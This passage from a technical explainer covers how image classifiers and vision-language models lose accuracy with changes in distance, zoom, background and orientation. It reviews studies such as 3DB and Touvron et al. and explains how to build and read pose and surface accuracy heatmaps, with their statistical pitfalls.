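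Upright objects were much less sensitive to distance. In the preliminary check on familiar views, Inception-v3 labelled 84.2% of renders correctly at 4 units, 84.4% at 6 and 81.1% at 8. Going from 4 to 8 units cuts the object's apparent area to about a quarter, but it lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. That drop may be due to chance, because each figure comes from 360 renders (30 objects at 12 headings) and has a standard error of about two points.

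The two tests differ in orientation as well as in the range of distances. In the depth experiment, as in the rotation tests, most starting poses were tilted and many were probably close to being misclassified, so a modest change in size could change the classification. The evidence is consistent with a classifier that tolerates a twofold change in distance when an object is upright and much less when it is tilted. Repeating the depth experiment with upright, centred objects over the full 28 units would test this directly.

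High-confidence errors were spread almost evenly over all depths, so even objects close to the camera could be misclassified. Depth also affected which wrong label appeared, and Alcorn and colleagues based one of their search methods on this. To find a pose that would produce a chosen wrong label, they tried ten random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths, then searched further between the two depths that had worked best.

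### Zoom and background together

Leclerc and colleagues varied zoom along with orientation and background, and found that ResNet-18's accuracy depended strongly on zoom, though more for some objects than others. Symmetry helps less with changes in zoom than with rotation, because a tennis ball looks much the same when rotated but smaller from farther away.

At a zoom factor of 2, the classifier was generally very accurate on images of an orange, but it failed in one setting, a well-lit mountain landscape in the late afternoon. Neither the orange's large size nor the mountain background was enough to cause the failure alone, so zoom and background interact, as orientation and zoom can.

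Separate averages for zoom and background can hide such a failure almost completely. In an invented example, a tester renders an orange against 20 backgrounds at five zoom levels. At four of the levels, accuracy is 0.80 against every background. At 2x, it is 0.95 against 19 backgrounds and 0.05 against the mountains.

The mean accuracy at 2x is then 0.905, which makes it the best of the five levels. The mean for the mountains is 0.65, compared with 0.83 for each of the other backgrounds, so the mountains look somewhat difficult. If zoom and background had independent effects that simply added up, the accuracy to expect for the orange at 2x in the mountains would be

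mean at 2x + mean for the mountains − overall mean = 0.905 + 0.65 − 0.821 = 0.734

The measured accuracy is 0.05. The problem is visible only in a table of all 100 combinations, and filling that table takes a lot of computation, because 50 random orientations per combination add up to 5,000 renders for a single object.

Leclerc and colleagues do not explain why the orange failed there. In 3DB the panorama supplies both the scenery and the lighting, so either could be the cause, but the lighting may be a better candidate. At a factor of 1 the object already nearly fills the frame. If a factor of 2 doubles its width, a centred orange would overflow the picture and hide nearly all of the landscape, leaving mostly peel in late-afternoon light. However, the renders also varied the object's position, so some would still have shown the mountains. Rendering the orange under the same light against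 a plain backdrop would separate the two causes.

Results for a coffee mug would not have predicted the failure. When Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in all 408 of their panoramas, accuracy was highest on backgrounds with tags such as "mountain" and lowest in cluttered city and indoor scenes. Accuracy also tended to be lower with more edges in the background. A smaller object leaves more of those edges visible, so zooming out may reduce accuracy partly because of the background, not only because the object is smaller.

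### The object size that training favours

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that ordinary training makes a classifier more accurate on objects of certain apparent sizes. Programmers usually train a network on random pieces of each photograph, so that it never receives exactly the same image twice. The software picks a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. In testing, the software shrinks the whole photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224 pixels.

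Take a square photograph H pixels wide, in which an object is r pixels wide. If the training rectangle is a square whose side is a fraction σ of the photograph's side, then

width in training = r · 224 / (σH)

width in testing = r · 256 / H

width in testing ÷ width in training = σ · 256 / 224 ≈ 1.14σ

The area fraction σ² is drawn evenly between 0.08 and 1, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1 and averages about 0.71. Touvron and colleagues estimate that an object appears, on average, about 0.80 times as large in testing as in training. In the extreme case, it appears only a third as large.

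If this mismatch lowers accuracy, enlarging the test pictures should raise it. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at several picture sizes and tested each version at several others. The test picture always showed the same central part of the photograph, so objects filled the same share of the frame and only the number of pixels changed. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

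| Width of test picture | Trained at 64 pixels | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

Every version was most accurate on pictures larger than those used in training. The network trained at 224 pixels was most accurate at 288, which is 1.29 times as wide. This is close to the factor of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.80) that would cancel the average mismatch.

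Larger pictures also contain finer detail, which might explain the gain without any mismatch in size. Touvron and colleagues tested this by training other networks on crops of a fixed size, which removes the random enlargement. The accuracy of the network trained at 224 pixels rose only from 74.6% to 75.2% at its best test size, and fell to 71.7% at 384. With the usual random crops, accuracy was still higher at 384 than at 224. Random cropping therefore accounts for most of the effect, though finer detail may explain the small gain that remains.

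*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* suggests that classifiers do badly on small objects more because the size is unfamiliar than because detail is lost. The network trained at 224 pixels drops from 77.0% to 29.4% on 64-pixel pictures. The network trained at 64 pixels gets 63.2% on pictures of that size, so they still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. About 34 of the 48 points lost come from testing the network at a size it was not trained on.

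Part of that loss arises at the end of the network. ResNet-50 averages its internal signals over the whole picture before assigning a label, and a small picture gives it far fewer positions to average (a 2 × 2 grid at 64 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 at 224). This pushes the averages outside the range the last layer was trained on. When Touvron and colleagues retrained only the last few layers for each test size, accuracy at 64 pixels rose from 29.4% to 41.7%, and the highest accuracy at any test size rose from 78.4% to 79.0% (reached at 384 pixels).

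*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) supports the same account with a network trained at several resolutions in parallel. Parallel training raised accuracy at the high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest. Both effects weakened when the mismatch between object sizes in training and testing was reduced.

Random cropping may also help explain the rendered results, provided that Inception-v3's training used similar crops. A crop can enlarge an object by a factor of up to 3.6 (1 ÷ 0.28) compared with using the whole photograph, but it never makes the object smaller. The network therefore learns to recognize objects across a wide range of sizes, and a twofold change like the one between 4 and 8 units would fall well within that range. Its training images seldom contain objects much smaller than they usually appear in photographs, like those at the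 far end of the 28-unit range. This would account for both the steady accuracy on upright objects and the clustering of correct answers near the camera.

It would not explain errors after very small changes in size, but another finding by Touvron and colleagues may be relevant to those. When they increased the size of the test images one pixel at a time, accuracy rose overall but fluctuated, with a large drop just after 256 pixels. The network processes a picture in fixed steps, and at some sizes the last step doesn't fit, so the network ignores a strip at the edge. Small differences in how an object lines up with those steps might similarly change the label the network gives it, although the experiment measured average accuracy over whole photographs, not the response to single objects.

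### Vision-language models

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about a picture. It usually consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 such models, including GPT-4o and several versions of LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL.

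The test images showed ten kinds of object (eight animals, a car and a plane) pasted onto plain colours and realistic scenes at six sizes relative to the background: 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/10, 1/15 and 1/20. The models had to identify the object and, in a second task, choose the direction of an arrow from eight possibilities. Pasting changes the object's size without changing its perspective or enlarging the background, so the design is closer to 3DB's zoom than to a real lens's zoom.

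Fan and colleagues examined LLaVA most closely because its code and training data are public. Its accuracy fell sharply as the object shrank and stopped falling when the object covered 1/100 of the picture's area, or a tenth of its width and height. They compared this point to the limit of human visual acuity and proposed it as a guide to when a model's answers become unreliable.

The comparison needs caution because accuracy on the objects was very low overall. Averaged over the sizes, the median model identified 17.7% of them, GPT-4o 31.9% and the two versions of LLaVA 1.6 about 4.5%. Accuracy that starts so low cannot fall much further, so levelling off may only mean that the model was already getting almost everything wrong. There were also no measurements between 1/5 and 1/10, so the decline could have ended anywhere in that interval. Such low scores on pictures of cats and bears are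 surprising, and strict scoring might contribute to them, for example if "dog" did not count as a correct answer for a Shiba dog. The arrow task is more informative because GPT-4o was right 69.5% of the time and LLaVA 1.5 50.8%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Nor do the study's robustness scores show which models cope best with changes in size. One of their main components is

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of accuracy across the variations

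A model that is wrong at every size has a standard deviation of zero in its accuracy, and so gets a perfect robustness score. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 100 for robustness to size on the object task with an accuracy of 7.9%, while GPT-4o scored 98.7 although its accuracy was four times as high. The published scores may also contain an error, because Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B-D have the same values on seven of the eight robustness measures even though they differ widely in accuracy.

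In a study by Fan and colleagues, all 21 models identified more objects when size varied than when orientation varied, perhaps because the size test included some very large objects. To see where errors began, the researchers compared the labels the encoder scored highest with the words the full model was about to produce. The two shifted together as size changed, which suggests that at least part of the language model's problem comes from the encoder.

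Newer models still have trouble when software resizes a whole picture. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on two sets of multiple-choice questions, applying 133 kinds and degrees of distortion to the pictures. On MMBench, the set that depends more on the picture, accuracy fell most with upsampling (enlarging a picture by computing new pixels) and with geometric distortions such as stretching. Heavy noise and compression often reduced accuracy less.

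The worst distortion lowered Molmo2-8B's accuracy by 33.9 points, from 88.4% to 54.5%. The model scored 40.0% without a picture, so the distortion removed about 70% of the accuracy it gained from seeing one. However, Saxena and colleagues altered the object and its background together, and resampling also changes fine detail. Their result shows that these models are sensitive to how software resizes a picture, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the object's size in the frame.

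## Heatmaps of accuracy over orientation and zoom

A pose heatmap shows how accuracy depends on two pose parameters at once. With the right axes, a failure that separate averages would hide appears as a dark cell. One example is the failure on the orange at 2x zoom in the mountains.

### Building a heatmap

The tester picks two parameters as axes, for example pitch and zoom, and divides each axis into intervals. Each pair of intervals makes a cell, and the cell's colour shows the share of its renders that the classifier labelled correctly. Three rotation angles and a zoom factor allow six pairs of axes. In each heatmap, the other two parameters, the background and the object's position in the frame are not on the axes.

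The 3DB dashboard has three settings for each parameter, which Leclerc and colleagues call heat map axis, slider and aggregate. Exactly two parameters must serve as axes. A slider keeps only the renders with one chosen value of its parameter. The aggregate setting keeps renders with any value, so each heat map cell averages over that parameter.

The invented numbers below show what aggregating can hide. They are for two cells of a pitch-zoom heatmap for a drill, rendered at four headings (yaw values).

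| Heading | Drill level, zoom 1 | Drill tipped 60°, zoom 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 180° | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 270° | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Aggregate | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When heading is set to aggregate, the two cells have the same colour, so tipping the drill seems harmless. If the tester switches heading to a slider and moves it to 180°, accuracy drops to 0.05 for the level drill but stays at 0.70 for the tipped one. The aggregate map doesn't show that the classifier almost always fails on the level drill at this heading.

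Each slider position uses only a fraction of the renders, here a quarter, so the colours become less reliable. A slider also selects exact matches, which suits a grid search with a few fixed values per parameter but not a random search, unless the tester bins the values first.

The heatmap that revealed the failure on the orange had zoom and background as its axes, with each cell averaged over orientation. This averaging matters little for an orange, which looks much the same from every side, but for a drill it could hide a failure that occurs at only one orientation. A dark patch spanning neighbouring angles would also suggest a continuous range of difficult poses, while backgrounds have no natural order, so it isn't meaningful that the dark cells are next to each other.

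### How reliable one cell is

A cell's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of renders. If the true accuracy is A and the cell holds n independent renders, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 · √(A(1 − A) / n)

With 25 renders and an accuracy of 0.5, the margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.25 / 25), or about ±0.20, so the cell's measured accuracy could easily be 0.35 or 0.65. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many renders. The table gives the rendering time for a map of yaw against pitch with 648 cells (36 × 18), each 10° wide, at the 15 seconds per image that Leclerc and colleagues report for complex backgrounds.

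| Renders per cell | Margin at accuracy 0.5 | Renders for the map | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.20 | 16,200 | 3 days |
| 100 | ±0.10 | 64,800 | 11 days |
| 400 | ±0.05 | 259,200 | 45 days |
| 2,500 | ±0.02 | 1,620,000 | 281 days |

With 25 renders per cell, two cells with accuracy near 0.5 must differ by about 0.28 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That threshold is too low when searching a whole map for its darkest cell, because even if the true accuracy were 0.5 everywhere, about 32 of the 648 cells would differ from 0.5 by more than the single-cell margin. A block of nine neighbouring dark cells is much better evidence than a single dark cell, because it pools 225 renders and has a margin of about ±0.07.

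The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0 or 1. It gives a margin of zero for a cell with no correct answers in 25 renders, but a classifier with a true accuracy of 11% would produce such a cell about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the renders are independent. If all 25 share the same few backgrounds, one difficult background can lower the accuracy of the whole cell, and the real uncertainty is larger.

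Narrower cells show more detail but contain fewer renders. Halving the width along both axes leaves a quarter of the renders in each cell and doubles the margin of error. Wide cells blur the boundaries between success and failure. In the single-angle tests by Alcorn and colleagues, a change of about 8° in pitch was typically enough to cause an error, so a 10° cell can contain both poses the classifier recognises and poses it doesn't. Such a cell has the same middling colour as one where the classifier is right half the time throughout.

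### Why a flat map distorts rotations

Yaws of 1° and 359° are only 2° apart, but a flat heatmap puts their cells on opposite sides, so a range of high-accuracy poses that crosses the edge looks like two separate ranges. Alcorn and colleagues met the same problem when they searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label. They stored each angle as a cosine and a sine, which have no jump at 360°, so they searched over nine numbers instead of six.

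Cells in the middle of a map can also be closer than they look. When all three angles run through the full circle, these two settings give exactly the same orientation:

(yaw, pitch, roll) and (yaw + 180°, 180° − pitch, roll + 180°)

An object at yaw 10°, pitch 80° and roll 0° has the same orientation as one at yaw 190°, pitch 100° and roll 180°.

When an object points almost straight up or down, many combinations of yaw and roll give nearly the same orientation. For example, if an aeroplane's nose is 5° from straight up, changing its yaw by 90° and its roll by 90° in the offsetting direction leaves it only about 7° from its original orientation. A map of yaw against roll at that pitch would show diagonal bands for almost any classifier, because the cells along each diagonal contain nearly the same view.

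Cells near the poles also cover fewer orientations than their size on the map suggests, for the same reason that uniformly sampled angles crowd there. Counting bright cells therefore does not give the share of orientations at which a classifier recognises the object.

### A map of 15 vehicles

Alcorn and colleagues also mapped the results of their test on 15 vehicles, in which only pitch and roll varied. The colour shows how many vehicles Inception-v3 labelled correctly at each pose. The correct answers form small patches, surrounded by the 83% of poses at which the network mislabelled every vehicle.

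The 83% also limits the network's average accuracy across the map. At the other 17% of poses, the network classified between one and all 15 vehicles correctly, so its average accuracy over poses and vehicles lies between 1.1% (17% ÷ 15) and 17%. The brightness of the islands shows where in that range the average falls.

Each vehicle appears once at each pose, and rendering it again would give the same image and the same prediction, so the cells have no sampling error in the usual sense. But the map is a single slice through six pose parameters, taken at a yaw of 45°, and the islands could move if the yaw, distance or another fixed value changed.

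If the pitch and roll axes both cover 360°, the map contains two upright poses far apart, one with both angles at 0° and the other with both at 180°. The second pose is upright because tipping a bus end over end and then rolling it over puts it back on its wheels, facing the opposite way. Two islands near these points would correspond to views of a front corner and a rear corner of an upright vehicle, both common in photographs.

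In their fully random renders, Alcorn and colleagues found that correct answers clustered around several values of each rotation angle. Because of the same duplication, upright poses alone would produce two clusters in pitch and two in roll, so several clusters don't necessarily mean there are several kinds of recognisable pose.

### Semantic maps and the search for robust regions

*Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) presents similar maps for four networks trained on ImageNet. The axes are the camera's azimuth (its direction around the object, equivalent to yaw) and its elevation, from 10° below the horizontal to directly overhead. Sampling both angles every 3° takes about 4,000 renders per map. The paper maps 100 shapes from ten classes, such as chairs, cups and bathtubs.

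The colour in these "semantic maps" shows the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This probability carries more information than a right or wrong answer, but it is not accuracy. A probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct label, while at 0.3 the label is correct only if no other class has a higher probability.

A small change in one teapot's azimuth reduced Inception-v3's score from 100% to almost zero, although people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle. Hamdi and Ghanem call such failures "traps" when they lie inside a region of high scores. Inception-v3 had more pronounced traps than the other networks, especially on complicated shapes such as chairs. Traps are hard to find by spot checks because the network classifies the surrounding views correctly.

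The objects in these maps always stand upright, so the maps cover none of the overturned poses that Alcorn and colleagues tested. In the top row, the camera is directly overhead, so changing the azimuth only rotates the image. All 120 cells in that row therefore show the same view at different in-plane rotations, and any change of colour along the row reflects sensitivity to in-plane rotation alone.

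Full maps become impossible as parameters are added. With 180 values for each of eight parameters, a map would need 180⁸ renders, about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore developed a search that starts at one view and grows a box around it for as long as the score stays high. With azimuth as the only parameter, the box is an interval from a to b, and their simplest version minimises

L = −∫ₐᵇ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²

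where f(u) is the score at azimuth u. The first term rewards an interval with a high total score, and the second penalises width, since otherwise the interval could grow for ever. At each step the upper end moves outward if f(b) is greater than λ(b − a), and the lower end follows the same rule. A wider interval therefore needs a higher score at its ends to keep growing, which helps explain why this version usually finds regions that are too small. Two other versions compare the total score inside the box with the total in a thin border around it, and they found larger regions. One of them also uses the slope of the score, which it gets from a renderer whose slopes Alcorn and colleagues found "surprisingly noisy".

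The search saves time by computing the score only at the corners of the box. A box in eight dimensions has 256 corners, so 800 steps of the simplest version take about 205,000 renders. But the search never checks most of the interior. A box can grow around an area where the classifier fails without any corner touching it, so a region reported as robust may contain the kind of failure that the full maps showed.

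Hamdi and Ghanem summarised each network by the average share of the map that its robust regions covered, starting from four fixed views of each shape.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | Average robust region |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 8.87% |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 9.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 16.79% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.5% | 7.92% |

The most accurate network has the smallest regions, so accuracy on photographs is a poor predictor of robustness in this test. ResNet-50's lead is less certain because Hamdi and Ghanem accepted a shape only if its average score from a ResNet reached 0.1, which favours ResNet-50 over networks that were not used to select shapes. The percentages also differ from the share of views a network recognises, because a network may recognise several separate regions and one box cannot cover them all.

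Finally, Hamdi and Ghanem averaged the maps over networks and shapes. They attribute the dark areas that the networks shared to gaps in ImageNet, and suggest that its photographs of cups may lack certain angles. This is plausible, but averaging removes only the differences between networks. All four networks could misclassify a view that hides most of a cup's shape, even if ImageNet contained many examples of it. Counting the training photographs taken from those angles would distinguish the two explanations.

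### Which unseen orientations a network can handle

With ImageNet, nobody knows exactly which orientations a network saw in training. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021, since revised), Cooper, Harari and colleagues removed this uncertainty by rendering their own training images. They used three categories: aeroplanes, cars and Shepard–Metzler objects, which are asymmetric figures of the kind psychologists use to study how people mentally rotate shapes. Each category has 50 instances, each a different 3D model. The network had to identify which of the 50 an image showed, so guessing would give an accuracy of 2%.

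In each experiment, between 10 and 40 of the instances were "fully seen", meaning the training pictures showed them in all orientations. The others were "partially seen" and appeared only in a small set of orientations, called the seed. In a seed, one rotation angle varies over its whole range while the other two stay within narrow bands, such as ±6° and ±14°. Each of the four seeds that Cooper and colleagues tried covers less than 1% of all orientations. The test pictures showed the partially seen instances in orientations outside the seed. The training set always had 200,000 pictures, 4,000 of each instance, so increasing the number of fully seen instances did not increase the number of pictures.

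Three angles, α, β and γ, describe each orientation. With these angles as coordinates, the set of all orientations forms a cube, which Cooper and colleagues divided into small cells, computing the accuracy in each. To show the results in two dimensions, they averaged over α in their main maps, so each cell there gives the average accuracy at one β and one γ.

Accuracy on the partially seen aeroplanes was highest close to the seed, in the middle of the map. A band of fairly high accuracy ran from there across the map and around its borders, forming a figure of eight around two dark holes. The orientations in the band are mainly in-plane rotations of the seed. Elsewhere, accuracy was at or below chance.

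The figure of eight results from drawing the angles on a flat map. In one of the seeds, α runs through the full circle but the aeroplane is still seen only from the front, which implies that α turns the aeroplane about its own long axis. The other two angles then set the direction of the nose, as latitude and longitude set a point on a globe. In the main seed, the nose points across the line of sight, for example straight down in the picture. Rotating the picture moves the nose in a circle, which forms a single ring through both poles of the globe. On the flat map, this ring becomes a line through the middle and a line along the border, and each pole becomes a whole edge. In the two holes, the nose points at the camera or directly away from it.

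With this geometry, in-plane rotations of the seed make up about 25% of all orientations but fill about 38% of the map. The network therefore appears to succeed over a larger share of orientations than it does.

When the seed lay in one of the holes, the training pictures showed the partially seen aeroplanes only from the front, and the pattern reversed. The network recognised them from the back, which has a similar outline, but did poorly at orientations in the figure of eight.

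Increasing the number of fully seen instances raised accuracy on the unseen orientations, mostly for in-plane rotations. This also happened when the fully seen instances were aeroplanes and the partially seen ones were Shepard–Metzler objects, or the reverse. The main results come from ResNet-18, but two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer behaved similarly on aeroplanes. Halving the number of training images did not change the conclusions.

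The failures outside the band may partly reflect the design of the experiment. In training, every picture with an orientation outside the seed showed a fully seen instance. A network could learn to treat such an orientation as evidence for one of those instances, which would push its accuracy on the others below chance. The design is less likely to explain the success on in-plane rotations, because this bias would have lowered accuracy there too.

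### Predicting the pattern

Cooper and colleagues then wrote a formula that predicts the map from the seed. It relies on the fact that a single turn, about some axis e and through some angle φ between 0° and 180°, leads from any orientation to any other. For a test orientation θ, the formula considers the turn from each orientation in the seed. The first term measures how small the turn is:

A(θ) = largest value of 1 − φ/180° over the seed

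The second measures how close the turn is to an in-plane rotation. Here c is the direction of the camera's line of sight, and both c and e have length one:

E(θ) = largest value of |c · e| over the seed

The product c · e is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Its absolute value is 1 if the object turns about the line of sight and 0 if it turns about an axis at right angles to the line of sight. The following values are for a seed with only one orientation.

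| Turn from the seed | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| 10°, in depth | 0.94 | 0 |
| 90°, in-plane | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90°, in depth | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90°, axis halfway between | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 180°, in-plane | 0 | 1 |

A is the same for all three 90° turns, so only E can predict that the network will handle one of them better than the others. For a 10° turn in depth, E is zero and only A predicts success.

The remaining terms deal with silhouettes. An aeroplane has nearly the same outline from above and from below, although the two views are 180° apart in depth. Cooper and colleagues turn the whole seed 180° about the γ axis and compute the same two measures from the turned seed, which gives S_A and S_E.

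Each of the four values then passes through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that pushes low values towards 0 and high values towards 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(a − xᵏ)))

The prediction is the sum

f(θ) = σ(A) + σ(E) + σ(S_A) + σ(S_E)

Each term has its own a, b and k, so the formula has twelve adjustable numbers. Cooper and colleagues chose them to maximise the correlation between f and the measured accuracy.

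With 40 fully seen instances, the correlation was above 0.8 for every seed and category, including the experiments that mixed two categories. Two baselines, a random map and a map that marks only the seed, had very low correlations. A correlation of 0.8 means that the formula accounts for about 64% of the variation in accuracy between orientations. The fitting maximised this same correlation, so it measures fit rather than success in forecasting, although a formula with twelve fitted numbers has limited capacity to match a detailed map by accident. Correlation also ignores the overall level of accuracy. The sum f can reach 4 and is not an accuracy, so the formula predicts which orientations are easier, but not how often the network will be right.

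The best single predictor depended on the object's shape. It was the small-angle term A for Shepard–Metzler objects, which have jointed arms, and the in-plane term E for aeroplanes and cars, which are compact and symmetrical. The silhouette terms helped in special cases, such as the seed in which aeroplanes appeared only from the front, but otherwise added little. As the number of fully seen instances rose, E predicted better and A predicted worse.

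Cooper and colleagues suggest that networks fail on rotations in depth because these rotations make some parts of the object hide others. This fits the results for aeroplanes and cars. It does not explain why A does better than E for Shepard–Metzler objects, since an in-plane rotation hides nothing on those objects either.

To see how success spreads from fully seen to partially seen instances, they examined the units in the layer just before the network's output. For each unit and instance, they compared the average activity x in the seed with the average activity y in another set of orientations:

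invariance = 1 − |x − y| / (x + y)

A unit with activities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.86, and equal activities score 1. Invariance was higher for the orientations that the formula classifies as easy, and it rose with accuracy. The scores for partially seen instances closely followed those for fully seen ones. Cooper and colleagues conclude that units learn to detect a feature, such as a particular kind of wing, in many orientations of the fully seen aeroplanes, and respond to the same feature on the partially seen ones. The evidence is correlational. Disabling the most invariant units and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a stronger test.

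These results come from a narrower task than ordinary image classification. The network identified individual models it had already seen, whereas an ImageNet classifier must recognise a new drill as a drill. All the renders had the same lighting, with the object centred and wholly inside the frame, so the maps contain no information about zoom. The main networks learned only from these renders, but a ResNet-18 first trained on ImageNet photographs produced much the same map after further training on the aeroplanes. The range of orientations in the training images is a more important difference, because in-plane success grew with the number of objects the network had seen in every orientation, and ordinary photographs show few vehicles or tools in every orientation.

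## Heatmaps on the surface of the object

A surface heatmap is a 3D model of the object with each point coloured by the classifier's accuracy over the renders that show that point. It groups renders by which parts of the object are visible, rather than by angle or zoom as a pose heatmap does. To make one, the tester has to know which point on the model each pixel depicts.

### From pixels to points on the model

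Graphics software paints a flat picture onto a solid object by linking each point on the object's surface to a point in the picture. It cuts the model's surface open and spreads it out on a flat sheet, where two coordinates, u and v, give each point's position. *Revisiting the Role of Texture in 3D Person Re-identification* (2024) describes the surface as "unwrapped and mapped onto a 2D plane". *Im2SurfTex* (2025), a method for generating surface colours, also copies colours from views of an object back onto its sheet. A surface heatmap copies the classifier's right and wrong answers onto the sheet in the same way.

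3DB can save a second image, called a UV map, with each render. In Leclerc and colleagues' demonstration code for a coffee mug, each pixel's red value encodes u, its green value encodes v, and its blue value separates the object from the background. A pixel with red 40 and green 200 corresponds to cell (40, 200) in a 256 × 256 grid.

The value at a point p is

H(p) = correct renders in which p is visible ÷ all renders in which p is visible

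The code keeps two counters per cell. Each render adds 1 to the "visible" counter of every cell that appears in it. If the label is correct, the render also adds 1 to the "correct" counter of those cells. A cell counts once per render even if it fills many pixels.

The code adds 0.0001 to each cell's number of visible renders to avoid dividing by zero, so a cell that the camera never sees gets a value of 0, as if the classifier had always failed there. In the demonstration, surfaces that face straight down never appear, because the camera looks down from a fixed direction and the mug turns only about the vertical axis. A tester should leave such cells blank.

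Close-up renders also have more weight. The render and the sheet are both 256 by 256, but the object fills only part of the frame, so each render misses many cells that face the camera. At a zoom factor of 1.3, a mug covers about 3.4 times as many pixels as at 0.7, so it registers in more cells. If accuracy depends on zoom, the surface heatmap partly reflects that dependence.

### How much detail the map can show

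A surface heatmap looks as detailed as the 3D model, but neighbouring points share most of their renders. Consider a distant camera and an object without hollows, such as a lemon. Each point is visible from half of all directions. If two points face directions that are δ degrees apart, the share of one point's renders that also show the other is

shared renders = 1 − δ / 180°

For points facing 30° apart this is 83%, so their colours will be similar whatever the classifier does.

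This overlap can hide a narrow failure. Suppose a classifier fails whenever the camera is within 20° of one direction and succeeds from everywhere else. The failures make up 3% of all camera directions and 6% of those from which the surface point facing the center of the failure region is visible. That point gets a value of 0.94, and the far side gets 1.00. A pose heatmap with 10° cells would show the same failure as a solid dark patch.

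Hollows differ from exposed surfaces because the camera can see into them from only a few directions. In a mug as deep as it is wide, the centre of the floor is visible only from within about 27° of the mug's axis, or 5% of all directions. Out of 1,000 renders in evenly sampled orientations, about 53 would show it, compared with about 500 for a point on the outside wall. A low value at the centre of the floor therefore refers to a more specific group of views, but at an accuracy near 0.5 its margin of error is ±0.13, compared with ±0.04 for the point on the wall.

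### The coffee mug's heatmap

Leclerc and colleagues made surface heatmaps of ResNet-18's accuracy on household objects in a 3D model of a studio room. Red marks high accuracy and blue marks low accuracy. They conclude that atypical viewpoints reduce accuracy and treat the maps as a source of hypotheses about individual objects. The drill was not among the objects, so no surface heatmap shows from which sides it is harder to classify.

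In a follow-up on the mug results, the classifier did worse when the side opposite the handle was visible and better when the bottom rim was visible. It did worst when the inside was visible. The code for the demonstration map counts both "cup" and "coffee mug" as correct, which the comments in the code describe as lenient. A map that counted only "coffee mug" could look different.

Two of these patterns have plausible counterparts in ImageNet's validation photographs. Leclerc and colleagues inspected these photographs and found that the network did poorly on mugs whose handle was hidden, and that it did worse when the camera was higher. The first result fits the low accuracy on the side opposite the handle, since that side faces the camera when the handle is behind the mug. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that camera height explains the result for the bottom rim. It could also explain much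 of the result for the interior, because views from level or below show the rim but hide the interior. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the groups in these comparisons were small.

### Why a surface heatmap shows a correlation

The caption of the mug's heatmap describes the red areas as those "whose visibility most improves accuracy". This wording is too strong because turning a mug to reveal its interior also changes its outline and may hide its handle, yet every visible point on the map gets credit for the result.

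An invented set of 100 renders shows how large the resulting error can be.

| Visible parts | Renders | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle only | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Handle and interior | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Interior only | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

The interior is visible in 40 renders. The classifier gets 4 + 6 = 10 of them right, so the interior's heatmap value is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. It gets 45 + 5 = 50 of the other 60 renders right, an accuracy of 0.83. A visible interior therefore seems to lower accuracy by 0.58.

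But the two groups also differ in how often the handle is visible. It appears in 50 of the 60 renders without the interior and in only 10 of the 40 with it. Holding the handle fixed gives two separate comparisons:

handle visible: 0.90 → 0.40, a fall of 0.50

handle hidden: 0.50 → 0.20, a fall of 0.30

The handle is visible in 60% of all renders, so the average fall is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42. About a quarter of the raw difference came from the handle. The handle's heatmap value, 49 ÷ 60 = 0.82, is inflated in the same way, because most views of the handle hide the interior.

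Even 0.42 may not be the effect of the interior, because within each comparison the renders that show the interior still come from higher cameras, and a mug seen from above has a rounder outline. Splitting the renders again by camera height would help, but the groups soon become too small. The 10 renders that show both the handle and the interior already have a margin of error of about ±0.30. A more direct solution is to keep the pose fixed and edit the object, for example by removing the handle from the 3D model.

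### Changing the liquid in the mug

Leclerc and colleagues made such an edit to the interior of the mug. They had noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the network recognised mugs partly by their contents. To test this, they wrote a 3DB control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, then ran a grid search over the mixtures, using only viewpoints from which the interior was visible. One person went from the hypothesis to the result in less than a day.

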